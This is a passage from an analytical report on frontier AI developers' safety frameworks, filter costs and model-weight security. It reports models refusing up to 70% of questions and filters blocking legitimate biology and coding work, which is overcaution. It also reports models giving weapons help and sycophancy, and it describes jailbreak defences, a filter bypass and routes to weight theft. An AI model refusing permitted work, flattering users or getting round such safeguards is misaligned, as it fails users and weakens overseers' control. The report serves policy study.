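Stelling and colleagues graded only the published frameworks, and they warn that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. The standards come from industries with decades of practice, so low scores are partly to be expected. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The gap between the median and the best peers is more informative than the absolute scores, because it compares companies with what others in the same industry have already promised.

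### System cards and tests of a rival's models

A framework sets out what a developer intends to do, and a system card reports what it found when it tested a particular model. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI revised the card twice in the month it was published, once to add results from updated tests. Such reports help rivals copy the testing as well as the reporting. For example, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included a public set of biology questions, which any developer can run, and trials of how much the model helped novices with biology.

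The developer still chooses the tests and writes the report. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each switched off some of its external filters so the other could study the model itself. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic's researchers used a version of Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models, then reviewed the results by hand and with another copy of Claude.

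OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their instructions encouraged cooperation, they often gave detailed help with bombs, drugs or terrorist attacks after a simple, direct request. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

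OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at protecting secret instructions but less resistant than o3 to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. In a test of how often models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other publish unflattering results about its models, a right that none of the twelve frameworks guarantees to outside evaluators. But the exercise required little from either company. OpenAI described the tests as fairly straightforward to run, and they covered models that customers could already use. Anthropic's researchers could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, and both companies warned against precise comparisons. The exercise is good evidence that rivals will cooperate on visible testing,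 but weak evidence about whether they would let each other examine unreleased models or internal security.

### Whether developers follow their frameworks

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, tracks changes to developers' safety policies and apparent violations of them. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group praised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models. It has been more critical since then.

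The clearest case is xAI, whose August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher argues that a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do, may pose a greater risk of loss of control. Drew also reported that the release violated the policy, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

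Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems, and the mode's score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new tests after a material improvement. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the older model's tests still applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. This inference is plausible but unproven.

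Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law in February 2026 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for hacking ability, without the safeguards against misbehaving models that its framework required. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitute measures. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

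A second dispute followed in September. In May 2026, OpenAI had published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no published tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Fortune report. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and the Midas Project objects that this framework does not rate loss of control separately.

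Anthropic also keeps two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and left its more detailed scaling policy voluntary. Gallagher calls the compliance document significantly thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. This arrangement does not violate the law, but it makes a violation less likely. OpenAI published its separate document about five months after Anthropic's. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond the law's requirements, so the two companies may have arrived at the same arrangement independently.

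The Midas Project is an advocacy group, and most of these disputes depend on how one interprets a company's own wording. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle them before a release. Still, the xAI case involves specific numbers, and xAI's defence relied on an exception for coding models.

The studies of executive pay suggested that late adopters would follow their policies less closely. xAI adopted late and has the clearest apparent breach, but OpenAI, the first company to follow Anthropic, faces the most allegations. This may be partly because OpenAI publishes detailed commitments that outsiders can check. Four companies are too few to settle the question.

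### How much credit competition deserves

Governments were also pushing for frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish one, and four more joined later. The deadline was February 2025, and that month Meta published its framework and xAI published a draft. They therefore seem more likely to have been meeting the deadline than responding slowly to Anthropic, which had published its framework 17 months earlier.

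All twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025 had signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published a framework. But Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that still had no published framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. Companies that already planned to publish may have been more willing to sign.

OpenAI's framework is the best evidence that competition helped the practice spread, because OpenAI published it within three months of Anthropic's and five months before the Seoul summit. But leading developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House by then, so government pressure may also have played a part. Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the summit, which makes it harder to tell whether it was responding to competitors or to governments.

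Companies also influenced governments. A California State Senate press release cited the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to argue for legislation. SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice have since added legal pressure, with fines of up to $1 million per violation in California. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53 to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry".

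## What safety practices cost the developer

The earlier examples used invented values for C and D. Dividing the commercial cost of a practice into four parts makes real values easier to estimate.

| Part | How to estimate it | Who knows the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and staff | Extra computing as a share of the total bill, plus salaries | The developer, which sometimes publishes percentages |
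| Worse service to legitimate users | Share of harmless requests refused, times what users would have paid for the answers | The developer, though outsiders can test samples |
| Delay | Extra monthly revenue from the new model, times the months of delay | The developer, though outsiders can guess |
| Lost customers or contracts | Yearly revenue from those who leave, times the years they stay away | The developer and, in part, its rivals |

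C covers computing, staff and delay, and D covers customers lost to rivals. Worse service costs the developer money only if users pay less or leave, so an estimate that counts a cancelled subscription should not also count the refusals that led to it.

When skilled people are scarce, salaries understate what a developer gives up by assigning them to safety work, because it also loses whatever they would otherwise have built. In the month before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It is even harder to put a dollar figure on strict security for model weights, because much of the burden comes from slowing researchers down.

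### Misuse filters

Misuse filters are the best-measured case because Anthropic has published figures for two generations of them. Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic itself.

The first generation of constitutional classifiers used two classifiers, both language models. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off at any point. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the filters increased the computing needed to answer queries by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. With the filters on, the system refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers, but it refused far more harmless requests.

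*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers then redesigned the system in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This caught attackers who asked the model to reply in riddles or code words, but it needed 50% more computing than the old pair. Next they added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the calculations the main model has already made while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

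| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million test queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less computing and is harder to bypass. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% extra computing on traffic to Claude Opus 4. That fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

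Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this comparison is much weaker. The 0.38% was the first system's increase in refusals over a model without filters, and *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's web page announcing that system, says the increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new filter flagged during a month-long trial. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the first system, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the like-for-like fall was about a third.

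Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a higher figure for the computing cost. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in some models the filters account for close to 5% of total inference costs and cut into the company's profit margins. He doesn't say which models or which generation of filter. Both figures could be right, because a classifier of a given size accounts for a larger share of the cost when it is paired with a smaller model. But each figure also supports the argument it appears in. The engineers were presenting a cheap safeguard, while Amodei was arguing that safeguards cost companies money and that governments may have to require them.

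Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic splits its computing about evenly between research and inference, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports OpenAI did in 2025, inference costs it about $20 billion a year. That split is a guess, so the figures that follow are rough. If the first-generation filters covered all traffic, they would take 19% of the total inference bill (23.7 out of every 123.7 units), or $3.8 billion a year. Filters that took 5% of the bill would cost $1 billion a year, and filters that took 1% would cost $200 million.

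Amodei worries that companies will save this money by removing their filters. He writes that nothing requires companies to keep them, and he compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by defecting whatever the others do. Better engineering weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because a company has much less reason to risk a scandal to save $200 million than to save $3.8 billion. Outsiders can also probe a filter, so they would probably notice if a company removed it.

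There is little evidence that more developers adopted filters once the cost fell. Amodei says that some other companies have them and some do not, but neither he nor Cunningham and colleagues name a developer that began filtering because it had become cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI already had a two-stage system in 2025, in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology. OpenAI, the clearest follower, therefore had filters before Anthropic published its cheaper design.

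A company that wanted to copy the new design would still have to train a probe on its own model, create examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and pay people to attack the resulting system. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version of theirs. These costs are mostly one-off, and they are a greater burden for a small developer than for one that spends $20 billion on inference.

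### Blocked requests

A broad safety filter can be cheap to run but make a model less useful. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, which a less capable Claude model answered instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for "weeks or months" while researchers improved the filter.

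By August, a retrained filter had cut the number of biology questions diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their research. These customers therefore got almost none of the upgrade's value.

Anthropic also set the hacking filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless. After Amazon researchers found a way around the filters, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often, which programmers notice quickly.

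Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a press report from the launch. When asked what share of harmless requests were refused, the company did not immediately answer. The 5% ceiling is a hundred times the weapons filter's 0.05% refusal rate, although a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects. Even so, the burden on users rose between 2025 and 2026 because Anthropic had a more dangerous model to guard, while the computing needed for filtering fell.

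Fable 5 had hidden restrictions on work to develop other frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that after users complained, Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and agreed to make the restrictions visible. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters. The apology suggests that complaints can change how a company applies a safeguard, but it doesn't show how many customers left.

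Safety training can also make the model itself less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. The Claude models' frequent refusals in OpenAI's 2025 test of whether models invent facts may be an example. A separate filter does not reduce the model's abilities on the requests it lets through, and a developer can loosen it without retraining the model.

### A month's delay

Developers have little reason to publish what a delay costs them, but a simple example shows the scale. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to a developer's revenue, spread evenly from the day of release, a month's delay defers about $0.83 billion. If serving the model costs half of that revenue, the developer forgoes about $0.42 billion in profit, or less if it can use the idle chips for other work.

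The tests themselves can be very cheap by comparison. Suppose a test programme costs $5 million, enough to pay ten specialists $500,000 each. A product that earns $10 billion a year brings in $5 million in under four and a half hours.

The cost of testing depends mainly on whether it delays the release. If the developer tests early versions during training, the testing programme may cost little more than $5 million. If testers can start only when the model is finished and need a month, the same programme costs about $838 million in spending and deferred revenue. This gives a developer a strong reason to shorten the final round of tests, even if it is willing to pay for good testers.

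The developer may never recover some of the deferred revenue, because customers who would have bought the new model may choose a rival during the month. Suppose these customers would have brought in $2 billion of the $10 billion a year. The total cost then depends on how soon they return.

| When the customers come back | Revenue deferred by the delay | Further revenue lost after release | Total |
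|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of release | $0.83 billion | None | $0.83 billion |
| Six months later | $0.83 billion | $1 billion | $1.83 billion |
| Three years later | $0.83 billion | $6 billion | $6.83 billion |

The same month's delay costs eight times as much if customers take three years to return, as they might after signing a long contract with a rival or building their software around its model. But high switching costs also make a developer's existing customers unlikely to leave over one late release. A developer with many such customers can therefore afford to wait longer than one that depends on winning new ones. When switching is easy, more customers may leave, but a better model can win them back.

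These figures assume that rivals keep to their own schedules. If every developer had to pass the same tests, customers would have fewer alternatives during the month. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes such a rule for the most capable models, with outside testing and government power to block releases. A common rule would remove much of the $6 billion, but each developer would still wait for its $0.83 billion.

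Anthropic faced an involuntary version of this in June 2026, when the American government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 three days after their release. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored Fable 5 nineteen days later. At the example's rate, nineteen days would defer about $0.52 billion. Anthropic's account of the episode gives no figure for revenue or customers lost.

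Lost government contracts, such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, are easier to see than losses among ordinary customers. Ordinary customers also leave over price, speed or a better competing model, so even the developer may not know how many left because of a safeguard.

### Safety's share of staff and computing

The largest developers do not routinely disclose how many people work on safety. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 opinion column in Mint, reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

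OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the count was too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic argued that its safety work is spread across its main teams, so the estimate of 119 safety staff there misses many people. This is plausible, since an engineer who speeds up a filter may not have "safety" in their job title. But Glass.ai deliberately included temporary fellows and people with vague titles.

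Anthropic has been more open about computing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers report how they allocate computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July. One week is a small sample, and the result depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. With the same assumed split between research and inference as before, 6% would be worth about $1.2 billion a year, close to the $1 billion cost of running filters at Amodei's figure of 5%.

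When a developer uses chips for safety research, it gives up their other uses as well as the money it spent on them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing among customers, safety research and research to make models more capable. To do more safety research, the developer must take chips from one of the other two uses. Taking them from customers worsens service now, while taking them from capability research delays better models. That delay leaves more time for safety research but also postpones the services those models would provide.

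Gan's theoretical model compares two sources of resources for safety work, customer services and capability research. Customers lose less when the resources come from their current services if the new models would greatly improve what they get, because a delay would then hurt them a lot. Below a certain threshold of improvement, they lose less if capability research slows. Gan measures the loss in services to customers, not in the developer's revenue, and the result does not come from company accounts. A developer might choose differently, since it keeps only part of the value that customers get and has to worry about rivals.

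### What compliance costs

Estimates of what safety laws cost developers are small and mostly cover testing and paperwork. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a nonprofit that favoured stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with a draft article of the European Union's AI Act. The draft differs from the final law and from the code of practice that followed. For a model trained with 10^26 calculations, several times the memo's assumed figure for GPT-4, compliance would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion needed to build the model. The share rose to 1.34% for a model trained with a hundredth as many calculations, because documentation costs the same for any model and testing costs grow slowly with size.

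The memo assumed that a team of five would spend three months on extra tests for the smaller model and more than five months for the larger one. It counted the team's salaries but not the cost of delaying the release. If the five months of testing for the larger model had to come after training, a developer in the earlier example would defer more than $4 billion of revenue, thousands of times the memo's estimate. A law requiring such tests could therefore cost developers almost nothing if it allowed testing during training, but a great deal if it imposed a wait before release.

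The final European code does not state a cost. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the code refers only to "significant investment of time and resources". It also cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that estimate covers AI systems in high-risk uses, not frontier models as such. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage judged even the most demanding requirements in that draft mostly feasible for big companies.

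A fiscal analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, which don't indicate what a developer would pay. The closest American comparison is a reporting rule that the federal Department of Commerce proposed for developers of advanced models. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) calculates that the department expected each company to spend about 333 hours a year on compliance. Industry groups called this far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and got estimates of 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year, which is weak evidence. But at $100 an hour, roughly the rate California's economists assumed for lawyers, even 1,140 hours would cost only $114,000.

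SB 53 is also less strict than SB 1047, the California bill it replaced. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators dropped yearly outside audits and the requirement to have safeguards in place before training begins. They also replaced fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, and 30% for later ones, with fines capped at $1 million. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in $1 million every 53 minutes, so one such fine alone would not persuade its developer to accept a month's delay.

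## Why protection of model weights lags

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, and the developer can't take the copy back. RAND (2024) concluded that, besides the weights, a thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. Running a leading model cost at most an estimated half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that models process), so $1,000 would buy at least 150 million words. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

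Theft of a model's weights could undo a developer's limits on who can use the model and how. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but limits Mythos 5 to invited organisations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report Anthropic published that month, points out that the two models have identical weights and differ only in Fable 5's broader filters. A thief who copied those weights would have the restricted model with no filters.

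By 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. RAND cites press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

### RAND's five levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier developers. The report lists 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, planting a spy among the job candidates and sending in soldiers.

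The experts rated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic defences. For example, RAND estimated that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software a model runs on, while the most capable state has more than 80%. Each security level is meant to stop one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

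| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive access |
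| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced network isolation, including measures that are not yet feasible |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort a state puts into stealing the model. SL4 should stop the kind of operation that a leading agency can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the rare target that a state attacks with a dedicated team and immense resources. The experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do, so the top two levels are the least certain.

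One SL4 measure limits how fast data can leave the hardware that stores the weights. At a gigabyte per second, a thief would need about 33 minutes to copy two terabytes of weights. At a megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. But the model's answers to customers are subject to the same limit, so a developer with more customers needs either a higher limit or more separate machines.

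RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls for reaching SL3, adapted from an American government standard. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and are designed to be introduced gradually within six to twelve months. RAND was similarly optimistic in 2024, when it named seven priorities, such as centralising all copies of the weights and reducing the number of people with access. None was in wide use, but RAND thought companies could achieve all of them within a year. By RAND's account, companies could reach SL3 mostly through effort and money, but would need new inventions to reach SL5.

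### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. According to Reuters' account in Daily Sabah, the rating came from two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Neither company stated its own level in the replies reported in Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*, a Greek account of the story. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more, and OpenAI said it used several layers of defence.

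Anthropic's own statements are consistent with the rating. In its August risk report, the company said its protections were designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws, and it added that no other frontier developer could stop them either. It listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a rule that privileged staff log in again every hour.

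This is a big improvement on 2022, when Anthropic's security team had two members, both part-time, as a former member recalls in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

Anthropic still had trouble with less advanced attackers in 2026. In April, it learned that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The company found out from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two weeks. The contractors could use the models but did not get the weights. Still, RAND's 38 attack vectors include vendors with access to a company's systems.

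### What developers have promised

Anthropic's main security promise is part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter safeguards it adopted with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two cover different attackers. ASL-3 excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic said it excluded them because the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

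On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, though it still promised to control basic insider risk. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, and RAND calls reducing that risk one of the level's main goals. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, and the Financial Times' sources placed Anthropic in roughly that position.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its own standard. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate spies at Amazon and Google, whose data centres run Claude, could extract the weights "without too much difficulty", though at great risk to their employers' business. Since ASL-3 requires protection against corporate spies, the post concludes that Anthropic is in breach. Outsiders can't settle this because it depends on the cloud companies' internal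 controls and on how thoroughly Anthropic checked them.

Anthropic has also weakened its promise to protect model weights from states. The next standard in its old policy, ASL-4, corresponded to SL4. GovAI explains that version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, moved SL4 into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, but it changed how it sets future ones. It used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker requirements and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

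Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows a gap between the security Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans for itself. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", while Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, it again recommends SL4, and Anthropic promises "moonshot" research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, a much easier promise to keep than a level of security.

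Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if it has strong evidence of them and the costs are comparable. This promise may rarely apply to weight security, because Anthropic can't see much of its rivals' security.

Other developers promise less, or promise it more vaguely. METR found weight security in xAI's framework, but outsiders can't check anything in the wording. Google DeepMind recommends security levels but does not commit to them. OpenAI accepts that models it uses only internally may need more security than its public ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as an exception among developers' policies, although "may need" leaves the decision to OpenAI. The problem does not arise for open-weight models, such as many of Meta's, because anyone can download them, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of such models.

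### Why the highest levels are unattractive

A model is most secure when it is disconnected from everything, but developers earn money by serving their models to millions of customers. RAND treats the need to keep models constantly available as a basic constraint on how far a company can isolate its weights.

Stronger security also hampers research. Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. World Journal's Chinese-language article *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports her warning that these measures would slow the companies down and have a real economic cost.

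No developer has published a figure for that cost, but it could be large. If stricter security made a year's work on a new model take 5% longer, the model would come out 18 days late. For a model that adds $10 billion a year in revenue, as in the earlier example, the delay would defer about $0.5 billion, not counting the price of the equipment or any customers lost to rivals.

Some measures need not slow anyone down much. RAND points out that most people who work with a model do not need to read its weights freely, so they can use a restricted interface instead. Knowledge of how to build a model is harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends compartmentalisation, in which employees learn only what their work requires, and adds isolated facilities at the higher levels. Researchers who can't discuss each other's methods will probably make fewer discoveries. This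 makes moving from SL3 to SL4 harder to justify inside a company than moving from SL2 to SL3, since the measures at lower levels are, as RAND notes, close to ordinary good practice.

Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. A developer that wants SL4 security for a dangerous model therefore has to start paying for it before knowing whether the model will be dangerous. A company that leaves its defences unchanged also becomes less secure over time. Anthropic's August report attributes this to new data centres coming online at providers whose security varies, and to attackers' abilities improving faster than defences.

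When a company does pay for security, hardly anyone can tell how well it works. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know of never become public. A developer with no known thefts may have failed to notice one, so even its executives can't be sure how well the security team is doing.

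A developer can't fix this by publishing everything, as it can with a safety framework, because a precise description of the defences would help an attacker plan around them. Anthropic published its ten controls but blacked out its caveats about six of them and did not say which six. The redaction is sensible, but readers would need the caveats to judge the controls. Better evidence would have to come from someone who can inspect the systems without publishing the details.

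Finally, much of the benefit of protecting model weights goes to people who don't pay for it. RAND distinguishes the long-standing commercial motive for guarding models from a newer one, the security of the broader public. One company's expensive security protects the public very little if a thief can get an equally capable model from another developer. The blog commentary on Anthropic's report claims that this is already the case, and that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 is about as capable as Mythos 5. This is only the writer's opinion, but the argument gets stronger whenever open-weight models catch up.

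### The private motive and where it runs out

Opponents of regulation draw the opposite conclusion from the value of the weights. Arnold, who disagrees with them, says they believe companies already have strong reasons to act responsibly, since companies want to avoid a technical catastrophe and Chinese dominance. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would also seem to need no encouragement to protect its weights.

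There is good evidence that developers have their own reasons to protect their models. OpenAI explained years ago that it gives outsiders access to its best models through an online service "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards months before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic also spends money to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on thousands of Claude's answers. One of its defences is a small model that paraphrases some of the text Claude writes between the steps of a task, which makes the text less useful for training.

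Two leading developers appear to have got most of the way to SL3, an expensive and largely hidden level of security, though no law required it. This is evidence that expensive, hidden practices can spread. The developers probably made this investment because the weights are valuable to them, which suggests that hidden practices can spread to the extent that they protect the company itself.

A developer's commercial incentive to protect its model weights depends on who might steal them. A competitor that steals the weights gains years of expensive work, and a leaker who posts them online lets customers run the model without paying. Either theft could ruin the developer, so it has a strong incentive to stop corporate spies, disgruntled employees and opportunistic hackers, who are the attackers covered by security levels SL1 to SL3.

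A developer has less motive to protect its weights from criminals who want a model for fraud or hacking than from corporate spies. The criminals are unlikely to sell the model to the developer's customers, so the developer mostly risks embarrassment and legal claims, while the victims bear the rest of the harm. It still has reason to build defences that keep many criminals out, because the same defences stop corporate spies.

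A developer has the least commercial reason to protect its weights from a state that would use the model in secret. A foreign intelligence agency could use a stolen model for years to break into other countries' systems without taking any customers from the developer, which might never discover the theft. If the state instead gave the weights to its own companies, the developer would lose sales, but perhaps not for long, since a newer model would soon replace the stolen one. In both cases the developer's loss could be small compared with the public's, and defending against these attacks requires SL4 or SL5, the most expensive security levels.

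When a developer protects its business by closing the easier routes to its model's capabilities, it can give a determined state more reason to steal the weights. Anthropic's August report notes that theft becomes a comparatively better option as companies tighten checks on customers and block distillation.

The companies' position just below SL3 fits this account but doesn't prove it. They may have stopped there because SL4 is so much harder, whatever their motives. The private motive also doesn't explain why they had apparently not quite finished SL3, which mostly covers attackers they have good reason to fear. RAND's list of 262 controls was only about three months old in December 2026, so they had not yet had the six to twelve months RAND allows. However, the seven priorities from 2024 had been public for more than two years.

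Companies also can't buy everything they would need to defend against a state. Rosen wants the American government to give them classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Compliance regimes already enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and RAND has studied them for lessons that could apply to AI developers.

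## Models and experiments on slowing down while rivals continue

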